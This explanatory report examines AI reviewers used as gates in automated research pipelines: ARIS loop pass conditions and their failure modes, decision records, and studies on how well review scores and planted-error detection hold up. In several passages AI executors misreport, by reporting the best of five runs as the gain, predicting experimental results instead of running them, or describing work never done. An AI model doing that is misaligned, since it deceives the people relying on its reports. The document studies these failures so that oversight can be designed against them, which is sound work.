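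The developers have since corrected this. In *auto-review-loop skill (ARIS)*, published under the developer's account name, wanshuiyin, as it stood in the project's repository on September 10, 2026, the verdict must be exactly "ready", "almost" or "not ready". The loop succeeds only if the score is at least 6 and the verdict is "ready" or "almost". The developers call the old "or" an "internal inconsistency" in the file, and a script now applies the condition. The default prompt still asks the reviewer to answer "Yes/No/Almost", so the agent running the loop has to translate the answer into one of the three verdicts. When the review uses the GitHub Copilot command-line tool, one of the available routes, the script checks the score and verdict against the reviewer's saved response.

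The verdict "almost" is a problem because it sounds like a refusal but counts as a pass. The command that calls the script passes it the score, the verdict and details about the models, but no list of open findings. The loop could therefore end successfully even if a reviewer gave a draft 6 out of 10, answered "almost" and described a critical weakness. The rule in Yang and colleagues' report is stricter, requiring a score above 6 and the resolution of every critical item. A middle category is safe if it comes with a condition and a consequence, as Brain Researcher's qualified claims do. "Almost ready, once the table reports the mean" has a condition, but the work still needs a change, so the decision should be revise.

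A loop that runs out of rounds can also look successful. Both versions of the ARIS file set the loop's status to "completed" after a positive assessment and also after the fourth round without one. This is meant to stop a later session from resuming a finished loop, and the last score and verdict remain in the same status file. But if a later step reads only "completed", that status doesn't show whether the reviewer was satisfied. The proposal pipeline in *NVAITC AI Scientist* returns a failure when its retries run out. Chen and colleagues' sample record for an exhausted budget gives that as the reason for stopping and lists the unresolved findings.

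An approval can remain in effect after the approved work has changed. The ARIS verifier guards against this by recomputing the hashes of the audited files and labeling the audit "STALE" if any file has changed. The current review loop also gives each run its own identifier, so an approval left over from an earlier run can't end a new one. The problem is less obvious in the NVAITC pipeline, which can require several passes in a row but generates a new output before each evaluation. If it requires two passes, the first applies to an output that has since been replaced, and the output it returns has passed only once.

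Finally, the review may be missing. Suppose a program blocks an artifact if the list of findings contains a fatal one and approves it otherwise. If the reviewer's server times out, the list is empty and the artifact passes. The current ARIS file prevents this by reporting "REVIEW_UNAVAILABLE" when no usable review comes back, and the loop then stops without an approval. In automated software checks, *PR Gate Output Contracts Specification v1* requires programs to count runs where the judging model was unreachable separately from runs where it abstained. Aviator's *understanding verification results*, the documentation of a commercial code-checking tool, lists a separate "error" status for cases the tool could not decide and advises sending them to a human. Counting a missing review as a rejection would keep the artifact from passing, but the executor might waste time looking for a fault that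 no reviewer had reported.

### Decisions on the five-seed claim

The table in the translation project includes the claim that cleaning the data raises the score by 2.1 points. That figure is the best of five runs, and the mean gain is 0.6 points. The claim as worded should get a revise decision. The logs are complete and the scoring is sound, so the executor can fix the table by reporting the mean gain with its confidence interval and removing the statement that cleaning raises the score.

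The reviewer can then approve the table, even though the experiment has not shown that cleaning helps. The reviewer is checking whether the evidence supports the claim, and it is accurate to say that five runs on one language pair gave an uncertain average gain of 0.6 points.

Block would be the right verdict if the reviewer found that test sentences had leaked into the training data, because all five numbers would then be unreliable and rewording the table could not fix them. Jin's definitions list this kind of leak as an example of a fatal flaw. The executor would have to remove the leaked sentences and retrain the models before any work based on the table could continue. Under Brain Researcher's definitions, the same decision might be "revise", since that verdict can send work back to be run again. Either definition works, but a project has to decide whether a revision can include a new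 experiment. Otherwise, two reviewers will use different words for the same instruction.

The reviewer could also use the other verdicts here. If the executor insisted that the average gain is 2.1 points, the reviewer could reject that claim and still return the table for revision. It could defer the corrected claim if the project requires results from a second language pair before a finding goes into the abstract. A human should decide whether to pay for 20 more runs, so the reviewer should escalate that question.

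ARIS's current loop might let the original table through. A reviewer could score the whole manuscript 7, answer "almost" and list the choice of the best run among the weaknesses. The loop would then stop, leaving the error to be caught in the separate audit of the paper's claims.

### A decision record

A record of the decision should show someone who wasn't involved what the reviewer decided and why. Brain Researcher's claim cards are a good starting point, and they include a field stating that the claim's status is not ground truth. For the first review of the translation table, a shorter record could look like this.

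| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | `results_table.md`, commit 4e1b7c9 |
| Question | Does the evidence support C1 as worded, so that it may go into the manuscript? |
| Review status | Complete (the alternatives are unavailable and unreadable) |
| Decision | Revise |
| Rule applied | One unresolved major finding |
| Finding F1 | Location: the gain reported for the cleaned data. Severity: major. Evidence: `logs/seed_1.json` to `logs/seed_5.json`. The table reports the best of five runs as the gain |
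| Required change | Report the mean of 0.6 with its interval, and remove the statement that cleaning raises the score |
| Effect | The table may not enter the manuscript; work that doesn't depend on it may continue |
| Who can reverse it | The reviewer, after checking a new version, or the project's owner, with a written reason |
| Reviewer and round | Model name and version; round 1 of at most 4 |
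| If the rounds run out | Record "ended without approval" and send the open findings to the project's owner |
| Evidence still needed | More runs, and a second language pair before any general claim |

A program can check the record before the work proceeds. If the review status is not "complete", the decision field has to stay empty. If the commit in the record isn't the current one, the table needs a new review.

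## What a reviewer's score can and cannot establish

Part of ARIS's condition for passing a draft is a score above 6 out of 10, and some systems accept or reject on the score alone. A number is convenient because a program can compare it with a threshold and a project can watch it rise from one draft to the next. But getting from a high score to sound work takes an argument, which goes roughly like this:

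- The reviewer would give the same work about the same score again.
- Better work gets a higher score.
- The score falls when the work contains a serious error.
- A score means the same thing in every field and at every stage of a project.
- Therefore, work that scores above the threshold is sound.

The conclusion depends on all of the premises, and a reviewer can satisfy one without the others. A reviewer that gives every paper a 7 is perfectly repeatable, but its scores can't separate good papers from bad ones. A reviewer that rewards careful writing may rank papers quite well, because careful writers are often careful researchers, but still miss a wrong number in the main table.

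Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which publish many of their reviews and decisions.

### Two committees, one paper

Developers usually compare AI reviewers with human ones, so it matters how well humans agree with each other. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, duplicated about a tenth of the submissions and sent the two copies to separate committees. Authors knew about the experiment, but reviewers didn't. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives results for 882 papers. Authors withdrew 118 of them after seeing the first reviews, which left 764 with two decisions.

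| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 percent. They made 401 acceptances in total, and the other committee rejected the paper in 203 of those cases, or 50.6 percent. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, that share would have been about 77 percent.

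The conference had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, with much the same result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that one committee accepted 43 of 166 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, also worked out where the disagreement came from. They modeled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all the paper's reviewers recognize, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. When they fitted this model to about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once generosity is corrected for, half of the remaining variation is opinion that the other reviewers didn't share. In a simulation with that much personal opinion and three reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on only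 about 63 percent of the papers they accepted. The real committees agreed on about half, a difference within the statistical error.

Raising the threshold would not have made the committees agree more. If NeurIPS 2021 had accepted only the papers that a committee recommended for a talk or another highlight, the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers and agreed on three. Highlights also depend on how many people a paper would interest, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a project that raises its threshold from 6 to 8 can't assume that the papers above it are a more dependable selection.

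The organizers later asked senior committee members about papers with conflicting decisions. In 48 percent of the answers, they called the paper borderline, in 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7 percent they favored the other committee's. More worryingly, some conflicts arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close prior work that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered their flaws fatal.

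A project can make an AI reviewer more consistent than a committee by running it several times and averaging the scores. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Matching human decisions

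Researchers often validate an AI reviewer by checking how often it agrees with a conference's decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Automated Reviewer, the component of The AI Scientist that judges finished manuscripts. The Automated Reviewer writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as an area chair (the committee member who turns reviews into a recommendation) and accepts or rejects the paper.

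The comparison used decisions from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model might have seen in training along with their outcomes. The other contained papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 50 percent, however few papers the conference accepts.

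| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepted, of papers the reference decision rejected | Rejected, of papers the reference decision accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The human row is based on the NeurIPS experiment. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second committee wrongly rejected 107 of the 206 papers the first accepted and wrongly accepted 96 of the 558 papers the first rejected.

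The Automated Reviewer matches a human committee on balanced accuracy but makes the opposite mistakes. The humans rejected half of the papers that their colleagues had accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of those that the conference had rejected. If a conference rejection counts as a flaw, the Automated Reviewer's recall on the 2025 papers was 48 percent, against 83 percent for the humans, and its false rejection rate was 17 percent, against 52 percent. That difference matters a great deal when choosing a reviewer for a gate. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer's ordinary accuracy was 65 percent, which a program could have matched by rejecting every paper.

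Even perfect agreement with the conference's decisions would not show that the reviewer had found any errors. If a committee overlooks an incorrect proof and accepts the paper, an AI reviewer that rejects the paper because of the error is scored as wrong, and one that also overlooks the error and accepts the paper is scored as right. Committees also reject many correct papers because they find them unoriginal or unimportant. A model can predict decisions from features that tend to go with acceptance, such as clear prose or a long list of experiments, without checking whether the experiments support the conclusion.

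Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, object to this kind of validation for a similar reason. Two reviews can make the same recommendation but raise entirely different problems, so the researchers had scientists judge the individual criticisms instead.

### Ranking papers

An AI reviewer that doesn't reproduce a committee's decisions might still tell better papers from worse ones. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on three review systems (OpenAIReview, coarse and Reviewer3) and on a single prompt asking a model to review the whole paper. These systems comment on passages and give no overall score, so the researchers counted comments, assuming that weaker papers would get more.

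One study sorted papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 into a strong group and a weak group in four ways: by citations, by awards and highlights, by human review scores, and by all of these combined. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of strong–weak pairs in which the weak paper received more comments, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50 percent.

OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 did best, with 83.0 percent on a set of 74 papers and a 95 percent confidence interval from 73 to 91. Reviewer3 reached 80 percent, and coarse reached 66 percent with the best model tried. OpenAIReview's result depended heavily on how "strong" papers were defined. It was 94 percent when human review scores defined the groups, but 66 percent when highlighted papers were compared with rejected ones, with an interval from 40 to 89 that includes chance.

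None of the systems was told to predict quality, so this is decent evidence that the number of problems a model raises is related to how good people think a paper is. It gives little support to a fixed threshold, though, because a ranking depends only on which paper is rated better. Suppose one reviewer gives a flawed paper 4 and a sound paper 6.5, while a more generous one gives them 7 and 9.5. Both rank the pair correctly, but with a threshold of 6, the generous reviewer approves the flawed paper.

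Reviewer models can differ widely in how many comments they make. Under OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 averaged 15.8 comments on strong papers and 22.2 on weak ones. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 2.2 and 6.8, but ranked the pairs almost as well, with 80 percent accuracy. If a rule refused any paper with more than ten comments, a paper with an average number of comments, whether strong or weak, would fail under GPT-5.5 and pass under Grok. Anyone who replaces the reviewer model therefore needs to reset the threshold.

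The groups also came mostly from the extremes, such as the 30 papers with the highest review scores and the 30 with the lowest. They included few borderline papers, whose outcome depends on where the threshold is set. Nguyen and colleagues add that counting comments could undervalue a short review that describes a single fatal flaw.

### When the work is wrong

Using a reviewer's score to decide whether work proceeds depends most on the assumption that errors lower the score. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 to two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, and averaged three scores from each. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 out of 10 for the clear rejections, 5.4 for the borderline papers and 6.8 for the clear acceptances. Given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

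A threshold of 6 would roughly separate human reviewers' average scores for good and bad papers, but the models' averages are all above 6. Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor, reading the manuscript and both models' reviews before accepting or rejecting the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6 percent of the time, as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

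Alharbi then planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts. One kind of edit changed a speedup in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, and another reversed a conclusion but left the supporting text unchanged. The models identified 12.1 percent of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2 percent when instructed to cross-check the paper.

The experiment measured scores on the clean manuscripts and detection on the corrupted ones, so it doesn't directly show how much an error lowers a score. But a reviewer has no reason to mark a paper down for an error it hasn't noticed. Supplying the figures also raised scores while making detection worse. Qwen's average scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and its detection rate fell from 11 to 6 percent. In half of the text-only reviews, the models described figures they had never received.

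Both models are well behind current ones, so these numbers probably understate what a good reviewer can do now. But they show that a model can write a complete review, with strengths, weaknesses and a score, even when the score is almost unrelated to what people thought of the paper.

A project could run the missing comparison itself by scoring clean manuscripts and copies that each contain one serious planted error. The useful figure is the share of corrupted copies that the gate refuses, because the average drop in score doesn't show how many would get through. If clean papers averaged 7.4 and corrupted ones 6.9, the score would be responding to errors, but most of the corrupted papers might still pass a threshold of 6.

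In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the whole argument in one study. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an AI research agent write papers from the same keywords. To save time, the agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. A reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 then scored all the papers, and those averaging at least 6 counted as accepted.

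The reviewer accepted 78 percent of the machine-written papers and 49 percent of the human-written ones. The average scores were close, at 6.21 and 5.94, but fell on either side of the acceptance threshold. People compared the 15 pairs of papers in which the reviewer had favored the machine-written one by the largest margins. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of their judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3 percent. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favored the machine-written papers when used as reviewers.

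Most of the papers whose experiments were never run scored above the threshold. A reviewer with only the manuscript could hardly have known the experiments were never run, while a packet with output files would have made it obvious. But a threshold on a manuscript's score is supposed to work without those files, and here it let through the "plausible unsupported success" that Yang and colleagues worry about.

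Style accounts for part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40 percent of the text in human papers while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Revising papers in response to reviews also raised scores, but those revisions could change the content. The reviewers also tended to give lower scores to human papers with many negative words in their abstracts, such as papers on bias, risk and limitations. If the same tendency affects how a model scores results, the translation project might lose points by replacing its gain of 2.1 with an honest report of an uncertain gain of 0.6.

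### The same score in a different setting

Before this experiment, Li and colleagues had tested their reviewer on 100 human-written submissions, half of them accepted by ICLR. It predicted the decision correctly 73.7 percent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human scores, which is reasonable by the usual standards. However, the test included only human-written papers and did not reveal the problems that later appeared with machine-written ones. An AI reviewer in a research workflow reads mostly machine-written work, so validation on human-written papers may not carry over to it.

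A score also depends on the standard the reviewer has in mind. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from human reviewers and would probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. Members of the team judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The average of 6.33 that passed at the workshop would therefore probably have been too low for the main conference.

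The AI reviewers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* rated five agent-written papers as favorable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of the main track. Nobody had calibrated these judgments by running the same reviewers on papers with known human decisions to see which scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones. Calibrating on ICLR papers takes care because, as Alharbi notes, ICLR makes public only the final version of an accepted paper, which may include improvements made after the reviews. The AI and human scores may therefore be judgments of different manuscripts.

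There is even less evidence that a score carries over to other fields. Kim and colleagues point out that most studies of AI reviewers use papers about AI. The scoring and ranking tests by Yamada, Nguyen, Alharbi, Li and their colleagues all used such papers. A threshold chosen on machine-learning papers might work for a chemistry project, but these tests provide no evidence that it would.

What a score can establish also depends on the stage of the work. A reviewer scoring a proposal has to predict whether the experiment is worth doing, whereas a manuscript's score can, at least in principle, reflect what happened in the experiment.

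### Judging what is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make that forecast for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only judgments in which the researchers said they had strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and it limits how often any proposal may appear. This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree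 with the labels on these pairs 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent of the labels, and every other model's agreement rate was within the range that chance could produce. These were the easy cases, where somebody was confident and saw a large difference. The models also scored proposals one at a time, which is closer to what happens at a gate. In that version, Fable 5 scored the preferred proposal higher in 58 percent of the pairs.

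Two biases made the models' judgments less reliable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by as much as 25 percentage points, a failure of repeatability unrelated to the proposals themselves. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall result implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. In a research workflow, the same bias could favor an executor that closely follows the wording of its assignment.

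A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and asked about web search. The researchers did have little time, with 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. The labels also record the researchers' preferences, and a proposal they disliked might have produced the better result.

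Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With so few pairs, a model's result can be off by about 10 points in either direction, so the order of the models means little. A project has no good reason yet to let a model's score alone decide which safety proposal to fund.

Finished papers on open-ended questions are also hard to score because there may be no agreed answer to check them against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by taking two questions from unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asking the original authors to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that working code and a complete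 manuscript are poor substitutes for the opinion of someone who has already worked on the question.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported a larger test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the nine and came first, judged all 135 papers, checking each four times. It failed about 114 for lapses in scientific integrity, most often for describing work that the systems had not done. Human scientists always agreed with its conclusions about the direction of the research, but agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

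### Where a score is useful

A low score may be more informative than a high one. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited its papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size, so the scores did not predict which papers would be influential. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. These were human scores, and citations measure influence more than correctness. Still, the pattern fits a cautious use of scores, in which somebody looks more closely at work that scores low, and work that scores high still goes through every check.

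The ranking results support using scores to decide what to read first. If a project has 40 drafts and one person with time to read ten, reading the ten with the most comments from a single model should find more of the weak drafts than choosing ten at random. The same model has to review every draft with the same prompt, and the drafts should preferably be the same kind of paper.

The Automated Reviewer's agreement with ICLR means its scores can roughly predict what a similar conference would decide. Average scores over many papers can also show whether one version of a research system writes better-received papers than another, which is how Yamada and colleagues used them. But averaging doesn't remove the bias that Li and colleagues found. If the newer version writes more polished prose, some of its improvement in score may come from the prose.

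For proposals, the TASTE discussions are a better model for AI review than the scores. Part of the disagreement came from misreadings of the text, which discussion can correct. An AI reviewer could explain why it prefers one proposal and leave the choice to people who can challenge its reasons.

None of these studies supports approving an artifact because its score is above a fixed number. In the translation project, a manuscript that reports the best of five runs might well score 7. That score could put it near the bottom of the reading list, but someone still needs to compare its table with the five logs before it is approved.

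## How often model reviewers find planted errors, and how often they raise false ones

Researchers measure how often reviewers notice definite errors, like the one in the manuscript that reports the best of five runs, by planting errors in real papers. They change a passage so that it is wrong, ask for a review, and check whether the reviewer points out the change. They may also ask for a review of the unaltered paper to count false alarms. For the translation project, they could take a table that correctly reports a mean gain of 0.6 points, change the figure to 2.1, and see whether the reviewer objects.

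Experimenters who plant errors in a paper know what they changed, so they don't have to rely on human reviewers, who often disagree, to identify the errors. But planted errors differ from natural ones. An experimenter usually changes one passage and leaves the rest alone, so a careful reader can catch the error by finding another passage that contradicts it. An executor that had picked its best run would probably report the same figure, 2.1, in the abstract, the table and the conclusion, and nothing in the manuscript would contradict it. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a reviewer that finds 70 percent of planted errors may find a very different share of real ones.

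Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as altering it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. An executor that leaves four of its five runs out of the manuscript makes the same kind of error.

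These tests also don't measure how well a reviewer judges what matters. Planted errors must be objectively wrong and have a definite location, which rules out missing controls, dull questions and unoriginal ideas. A detection rate gives a misspelled word the same weight as a false conclusion.

### Thirty preprints, 357 errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints posted after the models' training data ended. Each paper had one clean copy and three corrupted copies, each with one error of each of four types. Across the three corrupted copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in all. These examples come from the astrophysics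 papers.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The abstract gives 0.35 where the body gives 0.34 | A 200-fold speedup cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes (it should be 4) | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, the body 14 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A product replaces a sum | A standard formula from relativity is wrong |
| Citations | A value from a cited paper changes from 14.3 to 16.5 percent | The text presents an observation as the prediction of a simulation | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
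| General issues | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The text mentions preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper | The abstract contradicts the body on how computing costs grow |

Three models from different developers judged whether each review had mentioned each error, and the majority decided. One of the researchers made the same judgments by hand for one paper and agreed with the models on 127 of 132. In the other five, the models counted the error as mentioned and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

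The team tested twelve reviewers. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two more used the same two prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent running on Opus 4.7. Three were publicly available systems: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, OpenReviewer-8B, and a small detector from Tu, Ma and colleagues' *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), which was trained on planted errors. The last was the team's own system, SKEPTHICAL, which uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and has a separate module for each type of error.

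The table gives the percentage of errors found in astrophysics, then in machine learning. It leaves out the two small models, which found almost nothing.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 47, 53 | 80, 91 | 74, 78 | 82, 84 | 70.6, 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18, 58 | 80, 91 | 76, 91 | 73, 84 | 61.3, 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27, 60 | 91, 87 | 71, 71 | 56, 76 | 61.0, 73.3 |
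| Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21, 58 | 79, 84 | 55, 78 | 58, 69 | 53.3, 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11, 27 | 58, 58 | 45, 62 | 36, 58 | 37.3, 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22, 29 | 80, 80 | 74, 78 | 67, 69 | 60.5, 63.9 |
| Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9, 13 | 56, 56 | 33, 40 | 49, 67 | 36.7, 43.9 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9, 16 | 42, 42 | 19, 24 | 44, 56 | 28.8, 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4, 0 | 13, 4 | 2, 11 | 27, 29 | 11.9, 11.1 |
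| Stanford (astrophysics only) | 9 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 40.7 |

SKEPTHICAL's lead over GPT-5.5 on astrophysics is statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead on machine learning could be due to chance. All three developers have since released newer models, so the totals are probably out of date, though the reasons for the differences are more likely to still apply.

The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields. The long prompt helped the weaker models most. It raised Gemini's total by 25 points on astrophysics and 40 on machine learning, compared with 1 and 17 points for GPT-5.5.

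Most of the benefit came from telling the model what to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave brief examples. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9 percent of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 76.1 percent in machine learning papers, which was not statistically different from SKEPTHICAL's performance. That is a good result for a single call, since SKEPTHICAL costs $2.41 and takes 24 minutes per paper. But the prompt named the same types of error that the researchers had planted, whereas a project writing such a list for its own gate has to guess which errors its executor will make.

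More severe errors were usually easier to find, but not always. Averaged over the ten reviewers that found a meaningful number of errors, detection of citation errors in astrophysics rose from 9 percent for subtle ones to 24 percent for blatant ones. For general issues, reviewers detected 54 percent of subtle errors, 41 percent of clear ones and 69 percent of blatant ones. Detection in machine learning was also lowest for clear errors. The subtle general issues were things like typos, which are easy to spot. The clear ones included invented evidence and methods that contradict the results, which matter much more when deciding whether to approve work.

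Finding one error in a paper also hardly affected the reviewer's chance of finding another. Each corrupted copy had four errors. If the reviewer finds each error about 70 percent of the time, it will almost always find at least one in a paper with four, but it will miss the error in about three of every ten papers that have only one. If it finds one error in the translation manuscript, that is no reason to think it has found the rest.

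### Running code and reading the cited papers

Tools help a model catch errors that it can't reliably find by reading. With the long prompt, Claude Code found 91 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79 percent for a single call to the same model. On mathematics the figures were 71 and 55 percent. The agent had written scripts to redo calculations. Tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which had fewer equations and numerical statements to check.

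Claude Code did not always use the tools it had. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it did worse than a single call. Even with the long prompt, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it had access to them.

SKEPTHICAL has a built-in procedure for checking citations. It selects up to ten important statements that rely on other papers, then up to three more that look suspicious. It downloads the cited papers and has a model compare each statement with its source, using only that source. In astrophysics, it found 47 percent of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27 percent.

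On machine learning, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with the long prompt each found 58 percent of the citation errors without opening any sources, slightly more than SKEPTHICAL. Someone who knew the field could have spotted 14 of the 45 errors without looking anything up, for example because the text credited a well-known method to the wrong paper, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The team estimates that these easier errors account for only about a quarter of the improvement over astrophysics. The models also did better on errors of comparable difficulty, probably because they know the machine-learning literature better. Retrieval is therefore most useful in fields that the model knows less well.

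SKEPTHICAL's main weakness was choosing what to check. Its reviews reported 21 of the astrophysics citation errors, but its citation module identified only 11 of these, and other parts of the system found the rest. The module usually missed errors because it had never selected the statements for checking. A workflow with a claim ledger already has a list of claims, so it can require the reviewer to check each one instead of letting it choose.

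Neither small model found more than 3 percent of the errors in either field. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, many of machine-learning papers, but found 1.7 percent of the errors in machine learning. This is probably because human reviews seldom point out a wrong sign or a changed digit, so they give a model few examples to learn from.

Tu and colleagues trained their detector on planted errors, but it found only 2.8 percent of the planted errors in machine learning. It had found 57 percent in their own test, which used single sections that all contained errors from the eight categories it had trained on. A high rate on one set of planted errors may therefore be a very poor guide to how a reviewer will do on another.

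### False alarms on clean copies

A reviewer could find many errors by objecting to everything. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Tu and colleagues measured the trade-off between finding more errors and making more unmatched objections, using single sections. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could report only its most confident finding, it found 48 percent of the planted errors, and 54 percent of its findings matched one. When it could report everything, it found 75 percent of the errors, but 27 percent of its findings matched. The unmatched findings aren't all false, because even good papers contain faults that nobody planted.

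Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by judging the criticisms of the clean copies. GPT-4.1 picked out the definite criticisms, or *flags*, and ignored tentative ones. Code then checked the flags about numbers, SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module checked those about mathematics, and panels of models judged the others. The *false-positive rate* is the share of these flags that turned out to be clearly false. Ambiguous flags count in the total but not as false, so a rate of 3 percent doesn't mean the other 97 percent were correct.

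SKEPTHICAL raised 106 flags on the clean astrophysics papers, of which 3 were clearly false, and 99 on the machine-learning papers, of which 4 were clearly false. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt had false-flag rates of 3.4 percent on astrophysics and 13.0 percent on machine learning. Most other systems had rates below 10 percent, but the two small models had the highest. With the 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5's rates rose to 17 percent on astrophysics and 21 percent on machine learning.

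These figures count flags rather than papers, so none of them is a false rejection rate. SKEPTHICAL raised about seven flags per clean paper. A gate that refused every paper with a flag would probably refuse nearly all the clean papers, even though very few of the flags were clearly false. "Clean" means only that nobody planted an error. Some of the preprints had real faults, so the study can't show how many a gate should have refused.

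The false-positive rate can also rise when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. On machine learning, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's flags from 131 to 69 and its false flags from 12 to 9. Its false-positive rate still rose from 9 to 13 percent, because the total number of flags fell by a larger proportion.

Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30 percent of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of flags about general issues. If a reviewer flags an equation as wrong, someone should redo the derivation, by hand or with software, before the paper is blocked.

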